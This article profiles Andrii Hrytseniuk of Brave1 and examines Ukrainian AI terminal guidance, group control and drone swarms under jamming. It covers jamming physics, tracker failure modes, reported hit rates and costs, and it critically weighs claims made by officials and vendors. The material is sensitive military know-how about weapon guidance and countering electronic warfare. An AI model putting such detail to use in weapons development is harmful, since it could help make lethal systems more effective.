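# Andrii Hrytseniuk on AI guidance and autonomy for drones under jamming

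## Hrytseniuk, Brave1 and the problem of jamming

Andrii Hrytseniuk is a Ukrainian technology manager who ran Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, from May 2025 to October 2026. Brave1 funds, tests and promotes weapons that private companies make. As its chief executive, Hrytseniuk often explained Ukraine's drone programmes to journalists. He repeatedly discussed jamming, the transmission of radio noise to cut a drone's link to its pilot or its satellite navigation. He argued that onboard artificial intelligence lets a drone finish its attack after losing the link, and that this is a first step towards one person directing many drones.

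### From banking to Brave1

Hrytseniuk spent most of his career in banks. He has over 20 years of experience in IT and was IT director at some of Ukraine's largest banks, according to *Top managers are being replaced at the Innovation Development Fund*, a report on his appointment by the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. One of those banks was Alfa-Bank Ukraine, which later became Sense Bank. The London magazine *The Banker* named him Chief Information Officer of 2022, according to Sense Bank's *Alfa-Bank Ukraine Won the International Award from The Banker*. In 2023 he joined the Ministry of Digital Transformation, where he managed development of the state services app Diia and designed an anti-fraud system for payments to the public.

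Hrytseniuk took over Brave1 in May 2025 from Nataliia Kushnerska, who had led the cluster since its founding in 2023. The ministry announced the change in early June. Hrytseniuk acknowledged that he had neither served in combat nor trained as an officer. In a January 2026 dev.ua interview, *We've made a huge leap. But there's still room to jump*, he described asking scientists and soldiers for lectures of a few hours each, and spending about a week on the finer points of lasers, thermal imaging and air defence. His account of guidance software is a manager's, based on what engineers and military units told him.

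Hrytseniuk's traceable public remarks on drones begin in 2025, after his appointment, but the case for AI as an answer to jamming predates them. At a NATO-Ukraine forum in Kraków in June 2024, Kushnerska told the defence publication Janes and other media that AI-enabled systems were a pressing priority for Ukraine. That December, Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital minister, predicted in an interview that the share of "autonomous drones with targeting" would rise significantly during 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine plans to increase use of AI-powered UAVs, drone swarms may appear* (2024). This was already the official position when Hrytseniuk took the job, so where he agrees with Fedorov or Kushnerska, his agreement adds little independent support.

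In January 2026 Hrytseniuk told dev.ua that he was in the right place and was not considering a move. On 19 October 2026 Brave1 announced his departure on Facebook. Militarnyi's *Andrii Hrytseniuk Steps Down as Head of Brave1 Defense Cluster* (2026) gives no reason. LB.ua's *Андрій Гриценюк йде з посади СЕО Brave1* (2026) also reported that the rest of the management stayed. Viktor Rudenko continued to run the Innovation Development Fund, the state body to which Brave1 belongs, and chief operating officer Iryna Zabolotna took charge of developing the cluster during the transition. News reports up to early December 2026 announce no successor.

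### What Brave1 does, and its stake in the argument

Eight state institutions, including the digital and defence ministries and the General Staff, founded Brave1. Hrytseniuk explained why in a July 2026 interview with РБК-Україна, *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів на понад 35 млрд*. Without a common platform, he said, different parts of the armed forces work with different groups of manufacturers, and no manufacturer can talk to every unit.

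Grants are the cluster's best-known tool. They range from 500,000 to 8 million hryvnias, depending on how mature the technology is. By August 2026 Brave1 had made more than 750 grants worth over 3.7 billion hryvnias, according to official figures in Главком's *Ексзаступник Мінцифри Борняков отримав нову посаду* (2026). The average is roughly 5 million hryvnias. Seven months earlier, Hrytseniuk had put the number of grants at over 800. The two counts may be based on different definitions, and the discrepancy suggests that such totals are approximate.

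Brave1 awards grants according to a list of priorities that it revises with the military. Once enough companies make a type of weapon, Brave1 drops it from the top of the list and leaves it to the market. By January 2026 this had already happened to ordinary FPV drones (small, cheap "first-person view" aircraft that a pilot steers through a live camera picture). Artificial intelligence had risen in priority, and was the subject of one of four large competitions that Hrytseniuk listed that month, with five categories of its own. So when he told interviewers that drones needed software to survive jamming, he was describing a type of product that Brave1 was paying companies to develop.

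Brave1 also arranges tests and finds experts for developers who run into problems, using its agreements with eight Ukrainian universities and the Dutch research organisation TNO. It drafts legislation too. Hrytseniuk told РБК-Україна that Brave1 staff wrote the law removing value-added tax from imported ground robots, and he counted more than 50 amended government resolutions and six laws.

Much larger sums pass through Brave1 Market, an online catalogue from which military units choose equipment. They can pay with e-Points, credits earned for results in combat. Drone sales exceeded 35 billion hryvnias in a year, and from spring 2026 e-Point purchases alone ran at about 5 billion a month, so one month's orders exceeded all the grants in the August total. Hrytseniuk said that grant money was barely noticeable compared with spending on finished weapons, but defended it by arguing that the benefits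 of a cheaper or more effective design extend across the whole volume of purchases.

This position gave him a wider view than a company founder or a pilot would usually have, because he dealt with manufacturers, front-line units, ministries and investors. It also made him a promoter. The IT Arena conference's speaker page, *Andrii Hrytseniuk*, describes his job as managing the development of technologies and then their "deployment and scaling at the front". In September 2026 he said that a Brave1-funded system was already bringing down Russian Banderol missile-drones, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 chief details new defences against Russian jet drones* (2026). He was well placed to know, but he was also reporting a success for his own programme. Brave1 has continued the promotional work without him. Two weeks after his departure was announced, it was launching a site where arms makers describe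 their products and state how much investment they want, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 запускає інвестиційну платформу для інвесторів та виробників озброєння* (2026).

When asked in January how often funded start-ups fail, Hrytseniuk said that Brave1 had sued only 11 companies for refunds out of more than 800 grants. He compared this with the venture capital rule of thumb that one success in ten covers the losses on the other nine. The two figures measure different things, because a start-up can honour its contract, and so avoid a lawsuit, but still produce nothing that sells. He acknowledged in the same answer that some companies had failed to scale up or had lost to better products, but did not say how many.

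When the interviewer raised complaints that units competing for e-Points had stopped sharing information with their neighbours, Hrytseniuk replied that Brave1 had not seen this, though there might be isolated cases. He more readily conceded smaller faults, such as the early failure to award points for laying mines.

He also withheld information on purpose. He told dev.ua that Brave1 worked on its most important innovations in "silent mode" so that Russia would learn of them as late as possible. This is a plausible precaution in wartime, but it means outsiders cannot infer from a missing figure either that Brave1 lacked the data or that the data were favourable.

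### How a drone loses its pilot

An FPV drone is usually a small four-rotor aircraft with a camera at the front and an explosive charge. It depends on two radio links, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying the camera picture back to the pilot's goggles or screen. The pilot flies by that picture, often straight into the target. Ukrainian forces adopted these drones widely because they can adapt them quickly, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

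Russia jams both satellite navigation and the radio link between pilot and drone. Losing satellite navigation hurts long-range drones most, since they fly to coordinates. Drones that a pilot steers by eye are most vulnerable to losing the radio link. Without it, visual guidance fails "and with it the drone", as David Kirichenko wrote for CEPA, a policy institute. He cites Russia's May 2024 attack on the Kharkiv region, when video feeds from Ukrainian reconnaissance drones vanished.

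Jamming causes trouble near the target because a radio signal in open air weakens with the square of distance. Suppose a pilot's transmitter stands 10 km from a tank that carries a jammer of equal power on the same frequency. Halfway between them, the drone receives both signals at equal strength. At 500 metres from the tank, the pilot is 19 times as far away as the jammer, so the noise is about 360 times as strong as the command signal. In practice, directional antennas help the pilot, and a jammer that covers many frequencies must spread its power among them, but the jamming still grows stronger relative to the command signal as the drone approaches a protected target. The command link usually suffers first because its receiver is on the drone, while the video receiver is with the pilot.

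The second way a drone can lose its link is by passing out of radio range behind terrain or the curve of the earth, which can block the frequencies that carry good video because they travel in nearly straight lines. Over smooth ground, the distance to this limit, called the radio horizon, is roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With the pilot's antenna on a 5-metre mast, a drone at 100 metres stays above the radio horizon out to about 50 km. At 20 km, it drops below the horizon when it descends under about 7 metres.

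Hills, buildings and trees usually block the line of sight much sooner. If a ridge 60 metres high stands 8 km from the same mast, the target could be on low ground 2 km beyond it. A drone descending towards that target at ten degrees would lose line of sight to the antenna at a height of about 70 metres, with some 400 metres still to fly. The pilot would lose the video and the controls at the same time.

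### The last few hundred metres

In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a 31-year-old Ukrainian pilot in the 58th brigade, call sign Mex, describes hitting a tank with a drone that could lock onto the target's image in its camera and keep flying towards it after losing the pilot's signal. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said. The attack is an example of where such equipment would make the difference, but one pilot's judgement of one strike cannot show how often it does.

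For most of the flight, losing the link briefly is a nuisance. The drone is high and far from the jammer, and if the picture breaks up, the pilot may recover it by climbing or taking another route. Once the pilot finds the tank and begins to descend, the drone gets closer to the jammer and sinks towards the radio horizon, just when the steering has to be most exact. At 20 metres per second, the last 400 metres take 20 seconds. If the link fails 400 metres out and the drone holds its course, an error of one degree puts it 7 metres off, enough to miss a tank about 3.5 metres wide. A tank moving at 30 km/h would travel more than 160 metres in those 20 seconds. If the link fails 20 metres out, the same one-degree error puts the drone about 35 centimetres off.

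The oldest remedy is to change frequency. The pilot's radio moves to a band that the jammer does not cover, or hops among many, and the other side then extends its jammers to match. This can keep the link working for weeks or months under jamming, but it does not help when a hill blocks the signal.

Fibre-optic drones use a hair-thin glass fibre instead of radio to carry commands and video as light. The fibre unwinds from a spool on the drone as it flies. Radio noise cannot disrupt the signal, and the link works beyond the horizon. However, the spool adds weight, the fibre's length limits the drone's range, and the fibre can snag or break. A drone pilot of Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press (2025) that he expected to see more of these drones in the coming year.

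Hrytseniuk also promoted remote piloting, which keeps pilots away from the antennas that attract enemy fire. The pilot sits in a distant bunker and connects over a network to a ground station near the front. By July 2026, Hrytseniuk called this standard for interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in the air. The ground station still communicates with the drone by radio, so jamming and terrain can still disrupt the link.

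The remaining answer to jamming is terminal guidance, in which a person picks the target while the picture is still good and a small onboard computer steers the drone through the final stretch. In Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov*, in October 2025, Fedorov described the aim as getting a drone to its target even after the connection is lost. Dozens of Ukrainian-made systems with some AI were in use by November 2024, according to a senior official in a Reuters report carried by The Christian Science Monitor. CSIS found that such systems typically automate only part of the work of finding, selecting and attacking a target.

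## His 2025 account: from a guided final approach to swarms

In September 2025, four months after taking over Brave1, Hrytseniuk told the Ukrainian station Radio NV how AI had entered drone warfare and where it was heading. *How AI and Drone Swarms Are Changing the Ukrainian Battlefield* (Low, 2025) reposts the English version by Demian Shevko of the New Voice of Ukraine. The transcript is more reliable than the summary above it, which mixes Hrytseniuk's answers with the interviewer's questions. It was the interviewer who said that terminal guidance would bring down more Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukraine in large numbers, but the summary makes this look like a promise from Hrytseniuk. The summary also drops the "almost" from his description of AI in weapons as "almost everywhere".

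Hrytseniuk began his account with one pilot flying one FPV drone by hand. Engineers and operators then developed terminal guidance to help that pilot hit targets more reliably. In his example, a drone attacking a tank passes behind a hill or a tree, or meets jamming, and AI completes the flight after the pilot loses control. The next step was group missions under one pilot, because a single drone often cannot destroy a valuable target. Software that marks possible targets followed, and then the swarm, which he described as many drones operating autonomously "even without a human link".

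He did not say who does what at each step. Public descriptions of such systems suggest this division of work:

| Step | What the machine takes over | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| One pilot, one drone | Little or nothing | Finds the target and steers all the way to it |
| Terminal guidance | Steering on the final approach | Flies to the area, picks the target and switches the guidance on |
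| One pilot, several drones | Routes for the group, without collisions | Sets the destination and takes manual control of each drone when needed |
| Target marking | Finding and labelling possible targets in the picture | Judges the labels and chooses a target |
| Swarm | Dividing the task and adjusting when a drone drops out | Sets the mission and the area; in the combat use reported in 2025, also orders the attack |

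Hrytseniuk compared terminal guidance to a car on autopilot. The steering is similar, but a driver can take back the wheel, while a pilot who has lost the link can neither correct the drone nor call it off. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the drone guidance company Sine Engineering, was more sceptical when he compared drones to cars in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. Explaining why his company is not pursuing full autonomy, he said that Tesla has worked on self-driving for ten years with colossal resources and still has no product that a person can be sure of. A drone on its final approach has a much easier job, since a person has already chosen the target and only a short flight remains.

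### How terminal guidance works

Once the pilot selects a target on the screen, the software "locks on". It finds the same object in each new camera frame and steers towards it. The Ukrainian developer The Fourth Law demonstrated this to CSIS with a moving truck. One switch put a red square around the truck and handed control to the software. One algorithm then tracked the truck while another flew the drone.

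Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers that distance in 10 to 15 seconds. If the pilot locks on to the target from outside the jammer's range, the drone no longer needs the link inside it. Long-range jamming is harder to beat, because the pilot may lose the picture before finding a target. VGI-9, a widely used system, partly addresses this by letting the pilot set the drone to hold its height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed zone. The pilot can then look for a target on the other side.

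Terminal guidance also helps when the link is working, because software on the drone avoids the signal delay. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 30 km/h travels roughly 17 to 25 metres. Hrytseniuk presented terminal guidance as a remedy for lost control and did not mention this advantage.

The guidance is not very exact, so the drone will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily where the armour is thinnest. With VGI-9, a pilot who still has a link can nudge the drone towards a weak point, but otherwise the software determines where it hits.

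### Following pixels and recognising objects

A basic tracker stores the patch of pixels that the pilot selected, then searches each new frame for the nearby patch that resembles it most. It has no information about what a truck is. Matching pixels can be enough for a dark truck on a pale road in steady light. But when the truck drives into shadow, its pixels darken and stop matching the stored patch. Under trees, leaves cover part of the truck, and the best match may be a piece of the treeline, which the drone then follows. When the truck turns, the camera captures a different side of it, which may not match the stored patch either.

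The drone's own movement makes matching harder. An object looks ten times as wide from 100 metres as from a kilometre, so the tracker has to keep replacing its stored patch with a newer one. Each replacement can include a little background, and these errors can add up until the tracker is no longer on the truck.

Software that recognises objects instead uses a neural network, trained on many pictures of trucks from different sides and in different light until it responds to features that trucks have in common. It can then find the truck again after it leaves the shadow or the trees, even though the pixels have changed. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, described this to the Kyiv Independent as one of the biggest changes in his company's software. Recognition still fails if the target stays hidden.

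Mex, the pilot who hit a tank using such a system, told Pavlov and Hunder of Reuters that it had been trained on motorcycles, cars and other objects. He said that if he placed his mark from two or three kilometres away, the system would adjust to the car. This makes up for imprecise aim, but if two vehicles stood close to the mark, the software rather than the pilot could determine which one the drone attacked.

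Recognising a type of object does not reveal which side it belongs to. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Kyiv Independent that most Ukrainian drone footage comes from cheap analogue cameras. Software trained on it can tell a tank from a person, she said, but telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, remains unsolved.

Target marking, the fourth step in Hrytseniuk's account, uses recognition earlier in the attack. The software draws a box around anything in the picture that resembles a target, and the pilot chooses which one to attack. According to CSIS, recognition ranges had grown from 300 metres to an average of about 1 km in combat by early 2025, and to 2 km in the best conditions. In Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* (2026), a soldier says that AI can detect and box a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not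 see. Earlier detection gives the pilot more time to decide before the link fails, but a pilot who cannot make out the target has to decide how much to trust the software.

Hrytseniuk's "almost everywhere" covers all these tools. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, has also said that virtually all the country's technological weapons contain elements of AI. The claim is plausible if AI includes basic trackers, which the Kyiv Independent compares to the focus tracking on a decent digital camera. But it gives little information about how capable the software is. Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

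### Finding the way without satellites

Terminal guidance keeps a drone pointed at something its camera can see, but it does not determine the drone's position. This becomes a problem when jamming blocks satellite navigation and the target is still many kilometres away. Hrytseniuk did not mention satellite navigation in the Radio NV interview, and all his examples of lost control concern the link between the pilot and the drone. The explanations of how a drone can find its position without satellite navigation therefore come from others.

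One method compares the ground with stored maps or satellite pictures. In RUSI's *Ukraine’s AI-enabled drones are trying to disrupt Russia’s energy industry* (2024), the analyst Noah Sylvia explains that developers train a model to identify geography and the target, then put it on a chip in the drone. Another method estimates how far the drone has moved between camera frames. It needs no map, but its errors accumulate. A drone that misjudges distance by 1 per cent will be 200 metres out after 20 km. Matching the ground to a map can correct the error if the ground has distinctive features.

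Ukraine's long-range attack drones show that navigation and terminal guidance are separate tasks. According to CSIS, these drones have to cross a belt of Russian jamming about 60 km wide along the border, and their routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. One such drone, the Lyutyi, flies parts of the route on its own, but a person mostly controls its final approach. With a guided FPV drone, the pilot flies the route and the software finishes the attack.

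Azhnyuk's company put navigation without satellites fourth in a five-step plan for autonomy, after terminal guidance, automatic bomb release and automatic targeting. That plan automates a flight one part at a time, whereas Hrytseniuk's later steps are mostly about how many drones one person can direct. This may be why he left navigation out, but those steps still depend on it, since one pilot cannot steer several drones to a distant area by eye at the same time.

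### One operator with several drones

In November 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine described a system that combines group control with navigation. According to its *Multi-drone control* (2026), the operator marks an area on a map and software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes.

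The Da Vinci Wolves battalion used the system to carry supplies and doubled its deliveries within a month. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine gave no starting figure and did not say whether the battalion had also gained drones or crews, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the system. The ministry also called the drones invulnerable to electronic warfare, but said secure communications keep them on course. If the drones need those communications, Russia can still try to jam the link.

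This is group control, the third step in Hrytseniuk's account. The software plans routes for the whole group, and the ministry does not describe the drones reassigning tasks among themselves. Hrytseniuk told Radio NV in 2025 that one operator could already control several drones. Fourteen months later, the ministry and Brave1 were still working to scale up the technology, and the battalion was among the first to use it systematically for supplies.

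### Swarms in combat

Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) uses "swarm" only for autonomous systems that perform a common mission with limited human control, though people often apply the word to any large drone attack. The drones in a swarm exchange information and redistribute targets after losses. A hundred drones launched together on programmed routes form a salvo. Drones can also follow a synchronised plan without communicating, but then the planners have coordinated them. By this definition, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian air bases with 117 FPV drones was not a swarm.

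Hrytseniuk used "swarm" in two ways. He first defined a swarm as drones that operate autonomously even without a human link. When the interviewer asked about current capabilities, he said the first swarm technologies were in use, "where different effectors communicate with one another". An effector is a weapon or other device that acts on a target. Communication between drones is a much weaker requirement than independence from people, and the evidence from 2025 supports only the claim that drones communicate.

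That evidence comes mainly from Swarmer, a Ukrainian software company covered by The Wall Street Journal (2025) on 2 September. Cherevko (2025) summarised the report for Ukrainska Pravda in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*. In one night attack on a Russian position, the operator set a search area and was to order the strike once the drones had located the target. One drone scouted and planned a route, while the others determined when to release their bombs. The software could also change the plan if a battery ran low.

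The drones coordinated with each other, dividing the work and settling the timing themselves, but a person still ordered the attack. Swarmer's system needed three people (a planner, a navigator and an operator) in place of nine, a smaller labour saving than "one operator, many drones" suggests. If both crews flew the usual three drones, the ratio fell from three people per drone to one.

An officer told the newspaper that his unit had used the system more than 100 times. Missions typically involved three drones. Other units had flown up to eight, and Swarmer had tested 25 and was preparing to test 100. Cherevko reports that the drones at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. If every drone sends a separate message to every other, three drones send 6 messages per round, eight send 56, and 100 send 9,900. Broadcasting one message to the whole group reduces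 the count, but the drones still have to share radio capacity.

Six months earlier, CSIS had found only small-scale experiments and no true swarms in the field. Yet DroneXL (2025) reported that, according to Ukrainian officials, swarm systems had been in use for over a year by September 2025, first for laying mines and later for attacks. The accounts may differ mostly over what counts as a swarm. Firstpost reported that Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute said Ukraine did not yet have a full-scale swarm in the strictest sense, but called even limited autonomous coordination an important milestone.

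Hrytseniuk's confirmation adds little to these reports. He told Radio NV that Brave1 could discuss swarms because publications had already shown them in use. He also said Brave1 generally talks about a capability only after wide use, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that swarms were "not yet mass-scale". Fedorov, one of his superiors, had predicted in February 2025 that the world would see AI-controlled swarms that year, according to United24 Media's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms to Revolutionize Warfare, Ukraine’s Digital Minister Reveals*.

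Swarmer's later count of more than 100,000 combat missions covers drones carrying its operating system "at varying degrees of autonomy", according to the company's own description, reproduced by Renaissance Capital. The total therefore includes an unknown number of missions in which the drones did not coordinate. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, puts the maximum size of a swarm at 690 drones, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*. That is far more drones than in any combat use that the company or its users have described.

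Kupriienko defines a swarm more strictly than Hrytseniuk, who speaks of communicating effectors. In Kupriienko's definition, every member must know everything about all the others and be able to decide independently, without a leader or a single point of failure. He acknowledged in the same account that such cooperation had not become widespread. Kryzhanivska reports that Swarmer had spent the previous six to seven months introducing its software on small drones, starting with groups of ten or more FPVs.

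Hrytseniuk told Radio NV that mass use was "a matter of time", but gave no date when the interviewer asked for one. In August 2026, eleven months later, Militarnyi judged that neither Ukraine nor Russia had achieved autonomous swarm warfare at scale.

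## Hit rates, cost and numbers in use, 2024 to 2026

In his September 2025 interview with Radio NV, Hrytseniuk said that if drones did not use AI, "we wouldn't have the mission success rates we see", according to the transcript that Low reposted. He did not give the rates. The only percentages he mentioned were for autonomy's potential, of which he thought Ukraine had not yet reached 30, 50 or 80 per cent. No hit rate or module price from him for AI-guided strikes on ground targets has been found, though he may have given one elsewhere.

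Testing his claim therefore depends on other people's figures for how much more often guided drones hit their targets and how many drones have guidance.

### The published hit rates

The earliest figures come from Brave1, ten months before Hrytseniuk took over. In July 2024 Max Makarchuk, who led the cluster's work on AI, told Reuters that most FPV units hit their targets with 30 to 50 per cent of their drones, and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10 per cent. Jamming was lowering these rates. He predicted that AI-operated FPV drones could reach about 80 per cent, according to the Kyiv Post's version of the report. Reuters repeated the numbers that November, attributing them to an unnamed official, in a story that The Christian Science Monitor republished as *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. The two articles almost certainly rely on one person's forecast.

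In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. She based this on interviews and reported that several people from different military organisations and companies agreed with the figures. But they may have been repeating a well-known estimate, since Makarchuk's 80 per cent figure had been in print for eight months. Bondar also described the gain as three to four times, which fits only a starting rate near 20 per cent, since a rise from 10 to 70 per cent would be sevenfold.

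The other figures come from The Fourth Law, which sells guidance modules. Its founder, Azhnyuk, told the Kyiv Independent that preliminary results from one brigade showed the hit rate rising from 20 to 80 per cent. *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*, by Litnarovych, reports his more cautious claim from September 2025 that the modules had made strikes by several brigades two to four times as effective and added only 10 per cent to the cost. From a starting point of 20 per cent, that would mean a hit rate of 40 to 80 per cent, which puts the single brigade at the top of the company's range.

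Le Monde reported ten hits in ten first launches. With so small a sample, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from about 69 to 100 per cent. If the true rate were 69 per cent, all ten launches would hit in about one series in 40 (0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.025). The interval is also valid only if nobody chose the series because it went well, and a newspaper would have been less likely to report on a unit with seven hits in ten.

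### Why the starting points differ

The figures for manual flying range from 10 to 50 per cent, and much of the difference comes from the pilots. Front-line operators told CSIS that small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed in 10 to 15 per cent of missions, while highly skilled operators typically manage 30 to 50 per cent. Makarchuk had earlier put the rate for most units at 30 to 50 per cent. Increased jamming between the two reports could explain part of the disagreement. Another military estimate, in a headline linked from Ukrinform's *Drones to independently identify targets due to AI*, put the effectiveness of both sides' FPV drones at 20 to 40 per cent.

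The benefit of guidance depends heavily on the pilot's skill. An 80 per cent hit rate is eight times that of a novice who hits 10 per cent of the time, but only 60 per cent more hits for a pilot who already hits half the time. The target matters too, since a truck parked in the open is much easier to hit than a moving tank with a jammer. None of these sources explains whether a drone lost on the way counts as a launch, or how much damage counts as a hit.

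How a hit rate counts lost drones is especially important, because terminal guidance helps only a drone that gets close enough for its pilot to select a target. If 80 of every 100 drones launched with guidance hit their targets, at least 80 got that close. If only 20 of the same 100 would have hit without guidance, at least 60 of the 80 failures without it would have happened in the last stretch of the flight.

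This is plausible where the jammers sit beside the targets, but less so where Russia spreads them along the front line. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that in 2024 one Ukrainian manufacturer blamed jammers spread this way for trouble keeping contact with drones after launch. The 80 per cent figure is easier to believe if developers count only the drones that locked on, but the gain per launch is then smaller.

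Hits are also hard to confirm. A pilot who loses the video link cannot watch the drone strike, so the attacks in which guidance matters most are the hardest to check. Dmytro Vovchuk, chief operating officer of the Ukrainian software company NORDA Dynamics, told Reuters that his company could not always confirm strikes visually. By late 2024 it had delivered more than 10,000 units of its targeting software. Vovchuk was certain of three destroyed tanks and mentioned many hits on supply targets.

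### What a hit costs

The average cost of a hit is the price of a drone divided by the hit rate. At 20 per cent, a unit uses five drones for each hit, so each hit costs $2,000 if a drone costs $400. The table compares this with other cases, using illustrative prices.

| Drone | Price | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance, ordinary pilot | $400 | 20% | $2,000 |
| No guidance, skilled pilot | $400 | 50% | $800 |
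| Guidance for 10% extra, doubled hit rate | $440 | 40% | $1,100 |
| Guidance for 10% extra, quadrupled hit rate | $440 | 80% | $550 |
| Guidance for $150 extra, doubled hit rate | $550 | 40% | $1,375 |
| Guidance for $150 extra, quadrupled hit rate | $550 | 80% | $688 |

The $440 price is close to the actual $448 that the Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy set for its 10-inch FPV drone with The Fourth Law's module, according to Litnarovych. If guidance added 10 per cent, the plain version would cost about $407, or $41 less. That difference is smaller than the module's price, which CSIS gives as $50 to $100 and the Kyiv Independent as $70, possibly because the module includes a camera that may replace the drone's ordinary one. The $150 is Makarchuk's 2024 estimate for a simple system that locks onto a shape.

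An ordinary pilot who hits 20 per cent of the time breaks even on cost per hit if the cheaper module raises that rate to 22 per cent, or if the $150 module raises it to 27.5 per cent. Guidance could therefore be worth buying even if its makers greatly exaggerate the benefit. Skilled pilots have less to gain. A pilot who hits half the time by hand would pay more per hit with a $440 guided drone that hits 40 per cent of the time.

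This calculation leaves out the crew, their ground equipment and the explosive charge, if the price excludes it. It also counts every hit as equal, although a tank may need several, and a drone guided to the tank but not to a weak point may leave it repairable. The calculation also omits some advantages of guidance. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, and that guided missions often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Launching fewer drones also gives the enemy less time to find and attack the crew. Vovchuk added that guidance made it worthwhile to attack some jammer-protected targets that had previously been too expensive to hit.

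### Soldiers' objections and the rival technology

The favourable figures come mostly from people who promote or sell guidance. Several soldiers who had used it by 2025 were much less impressed. Bohdan, a pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade, called it "still raw, unfinished tech" after his unit tested it. He said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* that it coped badly with moving targets, such as a vehicle on uneven ground. But manufacturers had told CSIS that the VGI-9 system could hit vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h, and the maker of ZIR, another system, gave a limit of 64 km/h. Bohdan's account and the manufacturers' could both be accurate if the developers meant a vehicle driving steadily across open ground.

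Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the 13th Khartiia Brigade, said that trees confused the software and that it could mistake puddles with a metallic shine for vehicles. He found it most useful when a target was already burning and clearly visible. In one operation in the Kharkiv region, his team turned it on only after the first hit on a hidden vehicle.

Poor products had already damaged the technology's reputation. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the guidance developer Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024, but that interest had collapsed by June. He blamed a company that sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training. He had a reason to blame a competitor, but his account fits reports that soldiers had paid for upgrades, seen them perform badly and stopped buying. Makarchuk made his 80 per cent forecast a month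 after interest collapsed.

Fibre-optic drones offered another way to beat jamming. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a technology executive who formerly chaired Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, argued that Ukrainian companies had concentrated on AI guidance while Russia attached fibre to its drones and produced them in quantity. Fibre, he said, was "far more effective than AI-based targeting", which often failed in unusual situations. He gave no hit rates, so his comparison is an expert's judgement, but it has a clear technical basis because a person steers a fibre-optic drone all the way to the target and is unlikely to misidentify it.

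The Institute for the Study of War similarly found in June 2025 that neither side had used drones with AI or machine learning at scale, and that both had turned to fibre optics after difficulties with machine vision. Its examples include a Russian Lancet-3 drone, filmed in early 2024, that locked onto an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. It also cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years. He said it normally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances but was mediocre on front-line drones, and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres.

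Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, likewise told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting worked best 40 to 120 km away, against fixed targets such as radars. Fibre is a poor substitute at those distances, because spools are typically 10 to 15 km long, and up to 50 km on a larger drone, according to Ukrinform. A Ukrainian drone commander known as Madiar told the agency that a fibre-optic drone also still needs a pilot. Fibre can replace terminal guidance as a way to counter jamming, but it does not bring Ukraine closer to Hrytseniuk's next step.

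### How many drones have guidance

Very few Ukrainian drones had AI guidance in 2024. CSIS reported that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million under contract. That count was incomplete, because NORDA Dynamics alone had sold more than 15,000 units of its software to drone manufacturers by November. Even with no overlap, the two totals would come to little more than 1 per cent of the drones under contract. Deputy defence minister Kateryna Chernohorenko told Reuters at the time that the armed forces were using such systems selectively, in special operations.

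So few drones have guidance that even a large improvement in their hit rate would hardly change the overall rate. Suppose guided drones hit 80 per cent of the time and the rest 20 per cent. If one drone in 200 has guidance, the overall rate is 20.3 per cent. Raising it to 30 per cent would require guidance on one drone in six.

Orders grew in 2025, when the drone software company Auterion received one for 33,000 modules for Ukraine, enough for less than 1 per cent of the 4 million drones a year that Ukraine had said it could produce. That September, Vyriy and The Fourth Law began mass production of their guided drone, and Azhnyuk predicted that most drones at the front would have similar systems within six to nine months.

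Official statements from 2026 do not show that this happened. On 18 April the defence ministry counted more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision in active use, and over 300 AI-related developments registered with Brave1, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine builds AI-driven defense ecosystem as over 200 companies develop drone technologies*. It repeated the figure of 70 in August, according to LB.ua's *Ukrainian Defence Forces use more than 70 AI and computer vision systems* (2026), and again in September. These are counts of products, and one product might be on ten drones or 100,000. They also cover more than terminal guidance. The 46 AI products on Brave1 Market included software for recognising targets and steadying the picture, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*. The ministry aimed to put computer vision and AI on all front-line drones, but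 it did not publish the current share.

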